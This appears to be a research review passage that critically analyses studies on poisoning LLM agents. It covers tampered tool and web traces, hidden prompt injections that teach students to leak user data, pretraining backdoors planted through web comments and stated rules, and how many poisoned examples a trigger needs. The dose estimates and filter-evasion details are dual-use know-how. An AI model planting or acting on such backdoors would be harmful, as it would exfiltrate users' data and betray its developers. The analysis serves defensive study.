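Boisvert and colleagues tested direct poisoning on tool use and web browsing. Their tool tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Qwen-2.5-72B attempted 500 shop tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customers. The researchers kept 4,000 samples from successful conversations. To make a poisoned sample, they put a bland privacy notice into a customer record that a tool had returned, then added a call immediately after it that sent the customer's details to an outside address. The agent then completed the customer's request.

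In the printed example, the record that carries the notice belongs to a different customer from the one in the conversation. A careful reader of the data might notice this mismatch, but an automated check that tested only whether the agent completed the task would miss it.

For the web tasks, the researchers used about 45,000 pairs of observations and actions that Murty and colleagues had collected on the WebArena sites. They copied randomly chosen pairs and left the originals in place. In each copy, they added a hidden element to the page's accessibility tree; the element contained an innocuous passage about website accessibility. They then replaced the agent's action with a call that sent the user's goal to a remote server. The original agent had no action for making such calls, so they added one for both training and testing.

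The copies make the trigger easy to learn, as the training objective shows. *SKT* writes the usual loss for training on a trace $\tau$ as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}(\tau)}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_1,x_2,\ldots$ are the tokens, or small pieces of text, that make up the trace. $\mathcal{A}(\tau)$ marks the tokens the student has to predict, normally those the agent wrote, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before a given token, including webpages. In an original pair and its poisoned copy, $x_{<t}$ is the same except for the planted passage, but the student has to predict different actions. To get a low loss on both, it has to let the passage decide which action to take.

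| Setting | Poisoned samples | Relative to the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Tools | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Tools | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | Lowest number with any effect |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

*Silent Sabotage*, a forerunner of this study, reported that modifying 5% of traces was enough to plant such behaviour. In the newer experiments, Boisvert and colleagues claim more than 80% success from 2% of the traces. That holds for the web tasks, but in the tool tasks, modifying 2% of the traces (80 samples) had almost no effect.

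The jump from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 tool samples is steep. The researchers ran three trials of each experiment, and their error margins are about what 345 test conversations would give, or three passes through the 115 test tasks. The trials therefore appear to be repeated tests of one trained model. Retraining the student on the same data in a different order might move the threshold, so 100 is a rough indication rather than a safe limit. The threshold also depends on the trigger's wording and the model's size.

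The attacker in these experiments needs a developer to accept the data. This is plausible because developers routinely download public datasets of traces that others have collected. A contractor who records demonstrations could also tamper with them. Gupta and colleagues had a person review each crowdworker's trace, but the reviewers were checking that the worker had finished the task and that the extension had recorded it properly.

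### Environment poisoning, from planted text to trained student

Boisvert and colleagues reproduced the method of Murty and colleagues for their web experiment and tampered only with the pages:

1. While the explorers browsed, the experimenters inserted a hidden element containing a prompt injection into the pages. The text was a false notice that made leaking the user's goal look like a necessary step.
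2. Some explorers obeyed. Their sessions now contained the planted text followed by the leaking call.
3. The labeller wrote goals for these sessions, and the judge approved some of them.
4. The approved sessions contributed 1,242 poisoned samples, or 2.3% of the student's training data. The whole set therefore had about 54,000 samples.
5. The experimenters trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the data.
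6. They put the same injection into pages during 165 test tasks, and the student leaked the goal in 91.65% of trials.

In the tool experiment, the attacker controlled one tool and put an instruction in its return value to make a call that leaked the customer's details. The attacker described this call as a compliance requirement. Of the 4,000 samples in the training set, 200 (5%) were poisoned, and the student model later followed the same instruction every time.

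The 2.3% for the web is a share of steps, and the share of sessions involved could be much larger. The original WebArena demonstrations averaged nearly ten steps, so if each poisoned session contributed one leaking step, the 1,242 samples came from over a fifth of all sessions. The share was smaller if some sessions contributed several.

Boisvert and colleagues treat the labeller and the judge as the two obstacles to a poisoned session. The original method may have a third, because a model goes back over the session and picks new actions once it is given the goal. That model might replace the leaking call with a sensible click, but it reads the same page as the explorer, including the planted text, so it might follow the injection as the explorer did.

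The researchers report how many poisoned samples passed the filters, but not how many planted pages the teachers had to visit to produce them. They also controlled the websites, so they could plant text wherever the explorers went. An outside attacker would have to guess which pages a teacher will open. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poisoned sessions can survive this kind of filtering and change a student, but much weaker evidence of how many pages someone would have to plant on the live web.

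That number depends mostly on how often the teacher follows injected instructions. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and developers now use stronger teachers. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, large open models followed only about 1% of the injections found on real pages. At that rate, the earlier estimate of 2,000 planted sites would rise to 200,000, nearly every site that Tang and colleagues used. An attacker who wrote the text for a particular teacher would probably do much better. Even so, a teacher that resists injections is an obstacle to environment poisoning, though it doesn't protect against a supplier who edits the traces.

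Screening the finished dataset is a weaker obstacle. The best of four screening models flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web samples. The samples it missed would still outnumber the 225 that had an effect in the direct attack.

### Does the poisoned student still do its job?

Boisvert and colleagues report that environment poisoning comes with a large improvement in task success over the "clean baseline", which would make the poisoned data look beneficial. But that baseline is the model before any agent training. Almost any useful set of traces would improve on it. The relevant comparison is with a student trained on clean traces, and their appendix contains one for the tool tasks:

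| Qwen-2.5-7B on the shop tasks | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| No agent training | 22.6% |
| Clean traces | 41.7% |
| Environment poisoning, 5% | 43.8% |
| Direct poisoning, 5% | 35.4% |
| Direct poisoning, 25% | 36.5% |
| Direct poisoning, 50% | 39.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. The environment-poisoned student did about as well as the clean one, so the improvement comes from the agent training and the poison adds no detectable improvement.

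All six students trained with direct poisoning completed fewer tasks than their clean counterparts. The smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, completed 36.8% of tasks after clean training and between 29.6% and 34.5% after direct poisoning. No single difference for the 7B model is conclusive, but the consistent direction of the results means that direct poisoning may slightly reduce task completion. A developer would notice the reduction only by training a clean student for comparison, which requires already knowing which traces are clean.

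The web tasks have no clean-trained student for comparison. The poisoned student completed 16.27% of them, up from 0.6% before training. Murty and colleagues trained the same base model on their own clean WebArena demonstrations and got 16.3%. They used all 812 WebArena tasks, while Boisvert and colleagues used a subset of 165, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the similarity suggests that a developer would have seen nothing wrong with the poisoned student's score.

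### Is this only prompt injection?

The students in the environment-poisoning experiments misbehaved after reading an injected instruction, which an unmodified model might also do. Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they tested the student's response to the same text before training:

| Setting | Obeyed before training | Obeyed after training on poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|
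| Tools | 17% | 100% |
| Web | 41% | 91.65% |

Training clearly made a difference, so the result is more than ordinary prompt injection, but it is less certain how much of the difference came from the poison. Before training, the web student could complete almost no tasks, and it may sometimes have failed to leak because it couldn't produce a valid action. Clean traces would have taught it to act competently, and a competent agent might follow an injection more often. The experiment lacks a control student trained only on clean traces and then shown the injection. Clean training alone seems very unlikely to raise the tool figure from 17% to 100%, since no clean trace contains the leaking call. Competence could explain more of the rise for the web, where the untrained model already obeyed the injection 41% of the time.

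The researchers didn't test the full attack they define. In their definition, the attacker pairs the injection with a harmless-looking trigger, such as a sentence about leather care, so that the student will later respond to the trigger alone. In the experiments, however, the injection itself served as the trigger, and the student saw the same injection again during testing. The results show that a student can learn to obey a particular malicious text, but not that environment poisoning can attach the payload to a harmless sentence.

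The web injection in the appendix ends with the same sort of passage about accessibility that served as the trigger in the direct attack. The experimenters could easily have tested the trigger alone by showing the trained student that passage without the instruction, but they report no such test. The result is hard to predict because the trigger and the injection always occurred together in the poisoned traces, so the student could lower its loss by relying on either. The injection is easier to rely on because it already had some effect before training.

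A filter that looks for instructions might catch the full injection but would miss the harmless passage alone. Learned obedience is still dangerous, because a student that used to ignore a text's instructions most of the time now follows them almost every time. The researchers conclude that poisoning can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection. Their evidence covers only one text in each setting, so it is unclear whether the students also became more likely to obey other injections.

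### When the teacher and the student see different things

The injection stayed in the student's training data because teacher and student both read text. In several newer pipelines, they receive different inputs. In Awadallah and colleagues' pipeline, the teachers read the accessibility tree and an annotated screenshot, while the student gets a plain screenshot. Gupta and colleagues' student also works from screenshots, but most of their synthetic traces come from teachers that read only the tree.

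This would defeat the web attack as Boisvert and colleagues ran it, because their hidden element doesn't appear in screenshots. The student would see a call that leaks data, with nothing in the screenshot to explain it. At worst, it might learn to make such calls occasionally on any page, and somebody would probably notice.

The same difference could also help an attacker. Suppose a page contains a visible, harmless sentence and an injection that appears only in the tree. The teacher reads both and follows the injection. The student's copy of the session then contains the harmless sentence and the malicious action, but not the instruction that connects them. Poisoned samples in the direct attack have the same form, and a hundred or a few hundred of them were enough for the attack to work on text-based students. None of these studies tested this combination.

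Two things would make it harder for an injection to pass from the teacher to the student. First, the injected action has to be one that the student can take. Tang and colleagues use a list of nine actions, such as clicking, typing and opening an address, and it includes no direct calls to outside services. Second, the teacher's reasoning may reveal the injection. Awadallah and colleagues train their student on the reasoning as well as the actions, so a remark about following a notice on the page would end up in the data, where a reviewer could find it. Tang and colleagues have another model rewrite the reasoning in a uniform style, which might remove such a remark.

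Developers who collect traces this way can check what the teacher read as well as what the student will see. They already have a reason to do so, since Awadallah and colleagues complain that accessibility trees are often "riddled with hidden or non-effectual elements" that distract their teacher. A developer who kept only the screenshots would have no record of those elements, so a later search of the training data would miss any instructions planted in them.

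## Can text on the public web plant a trigger during pretraining?

Text on the public web can probably plant a trigger during pretraining, although researchers have tested only parts of the route. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Poisoned traces enter during post-training, so the attacker needs a teacher agent to obey a planted page or a developer to accept tampered data. To poison pretraining, the attacker only has to get text into the collection.

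The model also learns more from that text than a student learns from traces, because it is trained to predict every word of every page rather than only an agent's actions. If enough pages state that a certain cue calls for a certain command, the model can learn the association even if no agent has ever obeyed the cue.

### From a public page to a training corpus

Many pretraining datasets begin with Common Crawl. Its crawler saves each page's HTML without running scripts. Developers then extract the main text, keep the languages they want, discard pages that break simple rules about length or repetition, and remove near-duplicates. Some also use a classifier to score each page's quality.

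*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these filtering steps check a page's form much more than its content. The researchers studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One service sends crawlers deliberately faulty code. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. Other tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of that text passed the filters, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share to 91.9%. Common Crawl had already stored 564 distinct documents from such tools, and one had reached FineWeb, a widely used pretraining corpus. The tools are meant to waste crawlers' time or degrade models, not to plant triggers, but a trigger would take the same route into a corpus.

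An attacker can also target a particular dataset, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it. The first is to buy expired domains. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and for $60 a year an attacker could have bought enough of the expired domains on those lists to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The second is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the site's regular snapshots. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out roughly when an article's turn would come. Volunteers would soon undo the edit, but the snapshot would keep it. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia was open to this attack, ignoring bans and limits on rapid editing. They did not edit any articles or poison any datasets.

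Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. It is also harder to protect than Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted version to check a page against and no curator who could spot a malicious edit.

### Comment sections as the entry point

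An attacker can publish poisoned pages on a new website, but reaching many established sites requires a way to write on pages that belong to others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, propose comment sections, where an attacker could post automatically, much as spammers do. They estimate how much of this text would reach a corpus with an analysis called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

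$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

A page is injectable if the attacker can put text on it, and that text is captured if it survives the conversion from HTML to plain text.

| Stage | How the researchers estimated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injectable | Searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software | 3.4% |
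| Captured | Replaced real comments with planted ones, averaging 38 words, and ran a standard text extractor | 71.9% |
| Not filtered | Put the resulting pages through the filters used for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

The product is about 0.13%, or one page in 750, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach that much, the attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section, which is 70–100 million pages in a monthly snapshot of 2–3 billion.

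The chance that a posted comment survives, about 4% based on the last two stages, is more useful to an attacker who wants a fixed number of poisoned documents. Most of the losses have little to do with the planted text, since pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%. One filter removes pages that aren't in English. If an attacker avoided those pages and the other rates stayed the same, about one comment in ten would get through.

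The first stage is less certain, because the researchers looked for comment software without checking whether a stranger could post. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. Spam filters and moderators would stop some of the posts on those pages. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform. All the survival figures assume that the crawler visits the page while the comment is still there.

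Advertisements did not prove a workable way to plant text in pretraining data. The researchers found over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, but none contained a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements loaded inside separate frames that the extractor couldn't read. An advertisement can therefore reach an agent that works from screenshots without entering a pretraining corpus.

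Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an artificial trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents, while a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore defend fairly well against odd strings but poorly against statements in ordinary language. A backdoor that relies on an exact web address would work only if the address survived unchanged, which this experiment didn't test.

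### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the corpus. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers used to express the attacker's task as a percentage of the corpus, which made large models look safer because their corpora are so big.

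Graf and colleagues combine this number with their own inclusion rate of 0.13% and estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a spammer could do in a short time.

However, 250 surviving comments contain much less text than 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A 38-word comment has about 50. Writing gibberish is also about the simplest payload, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need more examples to learn a harmful action. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that it might. The study fine-tuned (further trained) an existing 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls. It reports that the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training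 data, but that the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750.

A pretraining backdoor also has to last through post-training, which Souly and colleagues didn't test realistically. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already tested this for chatbots, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. Triggers that made the model write gibberish or repeat its prompt still worked after post-training, but a trigger meant to make it comply with harmful requests didn't. Only the simpler behaviors lasted, which left it doubtful whether a backdoor involving tool use would.

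### A poisoned corpus and a clean agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which up to 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by writing terminal commands.

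This post-training had three stages. First, the models learned to imitate about 144,000 example answers, roughly half of them about terminal commands. Next, they trained on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, they practised on 200 automatically graded terminal tasks. The imagined attacker knows nothing about these stages and can only add documents to the pretraining corpus.

The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The command is set during training, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time.

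The experiment compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger is a short run of a character that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger is a file path that contains the name of a particular AI company. Such paths would occur on that company's computers, so its staff and software would set off the backdoor during their normal work. A defender can't easily delete the paths, because the agent needs them to do its job.

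To produce the poison, the researchers had a language model write documents on thousands of computing topics in many styles. They inserted these documents at random into FineWeb, which others had already filtered, without passing them through a crawler or a filter. The experiment therefore starts after crawling and filtering, which is where the analysis by Graf and colleagues ends.

### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

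The poisoned documents were written to teach the rule in one of two ways. Some contained an invented conversation, following the design of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in which a user's message included the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Chat models mark the turns of a conversation with special formatting, and the attacker doesn't know which format the developer will use. The researchers therefore spread the conversations over 32 public formats and left out the one the finished agent would use.

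The other documents stated the rule in prose, as if it were a fact about some system. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentioned in passing that a step at one of the company's file paths now ran the command. The note contained no conversation and no assistant.

The headline success rate is the share of test requests on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The appendix also gives the average rate for a single attempt, which corresponds to the attack success rate as other studies measure it. For the 4-billion-parameter agent with 0.1% poison, after all post-training, the averages over three training runs were:

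| Trigger | Poisoned documents | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | State the rule | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary string | Demonstrate the rule | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | State the rule | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrate the rule | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The documents that state the rule are much more effective than the invented conversations that demonstrate it. They would also be harder to filter out, since a filter could find the conversations by their formatting. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which post-training then overwrites with thousands of normal replies. On their account, a statement survives because it teaches the model something about the world that normal replies never contradict. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the two sets of documents also differed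 in other ways, such as the number of styles (50 for the statements and 20 for the demonstrations).

The backdoor barely weakened during post-training. With stated rules and the ordinary string, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the agent's format. It rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and hardly changed in the next two stages. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

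### Reading the success rates

Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 attempts by pointing out that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. But they repeated the same request 32 times, and a real agent would mostly get different ones. With the rare string, this makes a large difference. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one hit in 32 attempts would be

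$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 44\%$$

The measured rate was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small set of requests. The agent never produced the command on about nine requests in ten, and produced it in roughly one attempt in six on the rest. An attacker whose string reached 32 different requests would have about a 44% chance of success, but an attacker targeting one particular victim and task would usually fail.

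The single-attempt rate for the ordinary string was 50.9%, which is alarming on its own. It varied from 37.2% to 61.8% between training runs.

A test counted as a success if the command appeared anywhere in the agent's answer. The researchers didn't run the commands, but a language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary-string test would work as written. Each test was a single request and a single answer, so the agent never encountered the trigger while using a tool. In the rare-string test, the researchers put the trigger in a passage such as a chat message or part of a log, then attached that passage to an unrelated task to imitate something the agent had read. In the ordinary-string test, the path was in the user's own request, so the 92.7% is a result for a request trigger. The same path could well appear in a tool's output, but the experiment didn't measure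 what would happen then.

### Why the ordinary string did so much better

The tests that produced 92.7% and 10.5% used different requests and trigger placements as well as different strings, so the choice of string doesn't explain the whole gap. Placement seems to matter little, since moving the rare string from the attached passage into the task itself only changed the rate from 10.5% to 12.5%.

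The kind of request probably matters more. The requests with the ordinary string were about setting up computers, and the paper's example is a request to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that request, so the backdoor only had to supply the attacker's address. For the rare string, the researchers excluded tasks about downloading or installing software, so the agent had to do something unrelated to the request. Testing both strings on the same requests would show how much of the gap is due to the strings.

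It is also unclear how precise the ordinary-string backdoor is. The agents never produced the command on 300 general terminal requests, and they did so in at most 0.06% of attempts when a harmless identifier replaced the rare string. But Hu and colleagues report no test in which a setup request contained a different company's path, so the agent may have learned to respond to the company's name, or partly to setup requests in general. Clean models never produced the command, as expected, because they had no way of knowing the attacker's address.

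The agent had learned more than a list of paths. After the first stage of post-training, its success rate was 92.0% on paths that appeared in no poisoned document and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact folders on a company's computers.

### Larger models and smaller doses

With 0.1% poison and stated rules, the backdoor became stronger as the models grew:

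| Parameters | Ordinary string, 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so size is a reasonable explanation for the trend. But these rates are averages, and individual training runs differed widely. For the middle size and the ordinary string, the 32-attempt rate was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another.

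The runs with less poison are harder to interpret because the researchers did each one only once. The smallest dose that had any effect on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. With stated rules and the rare string, the finished agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of requests. It did so in 0.07% of single attempts, or around 22 answers out of 32,000. It never produced the command without the trigger, so the effect appears to be real, but it is very weak. With a dose 20 times larger, the agent produced the command at least once on only 0.8% of requests, which shows how much chance affects these figures.

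Some results in the appendix don't fit the trend with model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The three models were trained on different amounts of text in these runs, which complicates the comparison. Still, the middle model's rate was far higher than its 4.0% average in the main experiment, where 0.1% poison came to about half a million documents of similar length.

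None of the five runs with 250 documents produced a working backdoor. That many documents were enough to teach models to write gibberish, but apparently not to teach these agents a command. The estimate of 6,300 comments is therefore too low for an attack like this one. If 4% of comments survive, planting 2,500 documents would take about 63,000 comments, and planting half a million documents would take about 12.5 million comments. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so each comment would have to be rather long. Attackers could instead publish the documents on their own websites, where these survival rates don't apply.

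The implications for the largest models, which have far more parameters and are trained on far more text, are uncertain. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe there, since the trend showed no sign of levelling off, but they acknowledge that they couldn't test this. A larger corpus gives no protection if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, but if the attacker needs 0.1% of the tokens, poisoning a corpus of a trillion tokens would take about five million documents of this length. The experiments with less poison are too few and too noisy to show which is the case.

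There is some evidence that larger models don't retain every kind of poison more firmly than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that praised one brand over another, with no trigger. Before post-training, 0.1% poison shifted the preferences of both the smallest and the largest model by about 19 percentage points. After post-training, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. When the poison was plain text without conversation labels, the largest model kept no measurable preference. Post-training may affect a brand preference differently from a command tied to a trigger.

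Developers of large models could answer this question by planting harmless triggers in their own pretraining data and checking whether the triggers still work in the finished model, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues recommended in 2024. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers of the Gaperon models added two such triggers to the pretraining data, which make the models switch from English to French or German. They did this so that other researchers can use the models to test ways of finding backdoors.

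## Which trigger texts does a model learn easily, and from how many examples?

A model can learn a trigger made of ordinary, meaningful text from between 50 and about 1,000 poisoned examples, depending on the model, the training method and the payload. A random-looking string can take more than ten times as many. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data, though the share affects whether the agent carries out the payload only when the trigger is present.

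### The experiments of 2024

Yang and colleagues, one of the two teams that introduced environment triggers, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,866 agent traces, of which 351 came from a simulated shop. They added up to 50 poisoned traces in which the agent favoured one brand, and tested two versions of the backdoor. In the first, the trigger was a user's request for a certain type of shoe. The agent then added the brand's name to its first search and considered only that brand. In the second, the agent searched normally, and the trigger was the brand's appearance in the search results. The agent then bought that brand even if another product suited the user better.

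| Poisoned traces | Share of shopping traces | Success, trigger in request | Success, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

Each figure comes from 100 test requests. The researchers also trained a control model on 50 extra traces with the same shoe requests but normal behaviour. This model bought the brand in 7% of the search-results tests, so extra practice at buying shoes doesn't explain the rise to 78%.

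Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to agents finding it harder to notice and respond to a trigger in an observation than to one in a request. This mostly restates the result. The two versions also required different actions. When the trigger was in the request, the agent only had to add one word to its opening search, and the results then contained little except the brand. When the trigger was in an observation, the agent had to find the brand in a mixed list and choose it over a better match. When the researchers widened both triggers to cover more kinds of clothing, the rates were 68% and 61%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 tests each.

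*BadAgent*, by Wang and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that the trigger's location is decisive. The researchers poisoned agents for three kinds of task. They trained a terminal agent to download and run a malicious program when the request contained a certain phrase, a web agent to click a hidden button when a page contained one, and a shopping agent to buy a particular product when it saw the listing. The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time for every combination of task, model and training method, and 91–100% of the time when the trigger was in a page or listing. The agents never took these actions on clean inputs.

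Those rates required poisoning a very large share of the training data. According to the paper's text, the share was half, but a table of results for different shares lists the same figures at 100%. The paper assumes an attacker who publishes the finished model and can therefore poison as much of the data as they like, so the main results are little evidence of what a seller who can plant only a few pages could achieve.

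The researchers also tried a poison rate of 20% on a 6-billion-parameter model. With one of their two training methods, all three backdoors worked every time. With the other, the hidden button worked in 91% of trials and the product listing in 86%, but the phrase in the terminal request worked in only 35%. Here the request trigger was the hardest to learn, the reverse of the shopping result, probably because the terminal agent had to write out a whole command, while the web and shopping agents only had to select the item that served as the trigger. These tests were small because the researchers held back only a tenth of the data, or about 35 sessions for the shop.

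### Meaningful passages and random strings

Boisvert and colleagues tested the wording of a trigger directly. Their web backdoor normally responded to a hidden passage about website accessibility. For comparison, they trained other agents to respond to a string of technical identifiers that looked random. They made both kinds of trigger in lengths of 100 and 500 tokens and measured how often each agent leaked the user's goal:

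| Trigger | Length | Success at 5% poison | Success at 25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful passage | 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Meaningful passage | 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Random-looking string | 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random-looking string | 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

The poison percentages are relative to about 45,000 clean steps, so 5% is roughly 2,270 poisoned steps and 25% is roughly 11,300. In the main experiment, the accessibility passage reached a 99.1% success rate with 454 poisoned steps. The shorter random string still failed in four trials out of ten at 25%, with about 25 times as many examples.

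The researchers suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. The surrounding text may matter too. An accessibility tree is full of element numbers and web addresses, so a random string hardly stands out there, whereas a paragraph about accessibility in the middle of an order page does. If this is the reason, a random string might be easier to learn in a customer review. The researchers compared one passage with one kind of string on one kind of page, so their results can't separate these explanations. Meaningless triggers can work in other conditions, as Syros and colleagues found with a fixed keyword in the tool results of coding agents.

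Length had no consistent effect. At 5% poison, the shorter passage and the shorter string both did better than their longer versions. At 25%, the shorter passage did equally well and the shorter string did worse. But 100 tokens is still a paragraph of about 75 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a web agent would learn a trigger of five or six words as easily.

Raising the dose of the shorter random string from 5% to 25% also reduced the agent's task success rate from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the drop to the large amount of poison needed to teach a difficult trigger. That may be right, but the agent with the longer string completed 19.4% of its tasks at the same dose, more than the agents with meaningful triggers completed at 5% (14.1% for the shorter passage and 16.0% for the longer one). Because success rates vary so much between agents, some of the drop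 could be due to chance in training.

### Small and large models

The same researchers trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model on the shop's tool tasks, with 200 poisoned samples (5% of the training samples) for each. The trigger was the privacy notice from their other tool experiments.

| Parameters | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
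| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

When 25% of the training samples were poisoned, or about 1,000 samples, the attack success rate on the smallest model rose to 99.7%. Training a small student model therefore gives some protection when few samples are poisoned, but none at this level.

The three larger models all had success rates at or near the maximum, so the test can't show whether a 32-billion-parameter model learns a trigger from fewer examples than a 7-billion-parameter one. Repeating the test with 80 samples would be more informative, because the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was only 1% with that many. Larger models learned the backdoor better in the pretraining experiment with company file paths, so they plausibly would here too.

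### The number of examples or their share?

*SilentCall* tested whether adding clean examples dilutes the effect of poisoned ones, using 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The trigger was the year. From a chosen year onwards, the agent made an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The harness puts the year in the agent's standing instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything for the deployed agent to read.

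The researchers built the training data from pairs of conversations about software work. The two conversations in each pair contained the same request and useful tool call, but the clean one had an earlier year, while the poisoned one had the trigger year and the extra call. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations ($N$) and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones ($B$). The researchers counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%.

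No backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000. Grouping the runs by the poisoned share, $N/(N+B)$, gives a less tidy picture:

| Poisoned share | Runs with an installed backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
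| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that installation depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, partly because it was less common at shares of 35–45% than at 25–35%. That dip is weak evidence, since it rests on 17 runs in one group, and installation otherwise rises with the share. The failures with fewer than 750 poisoned examples are stronger evidence. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough among a million clean ones.

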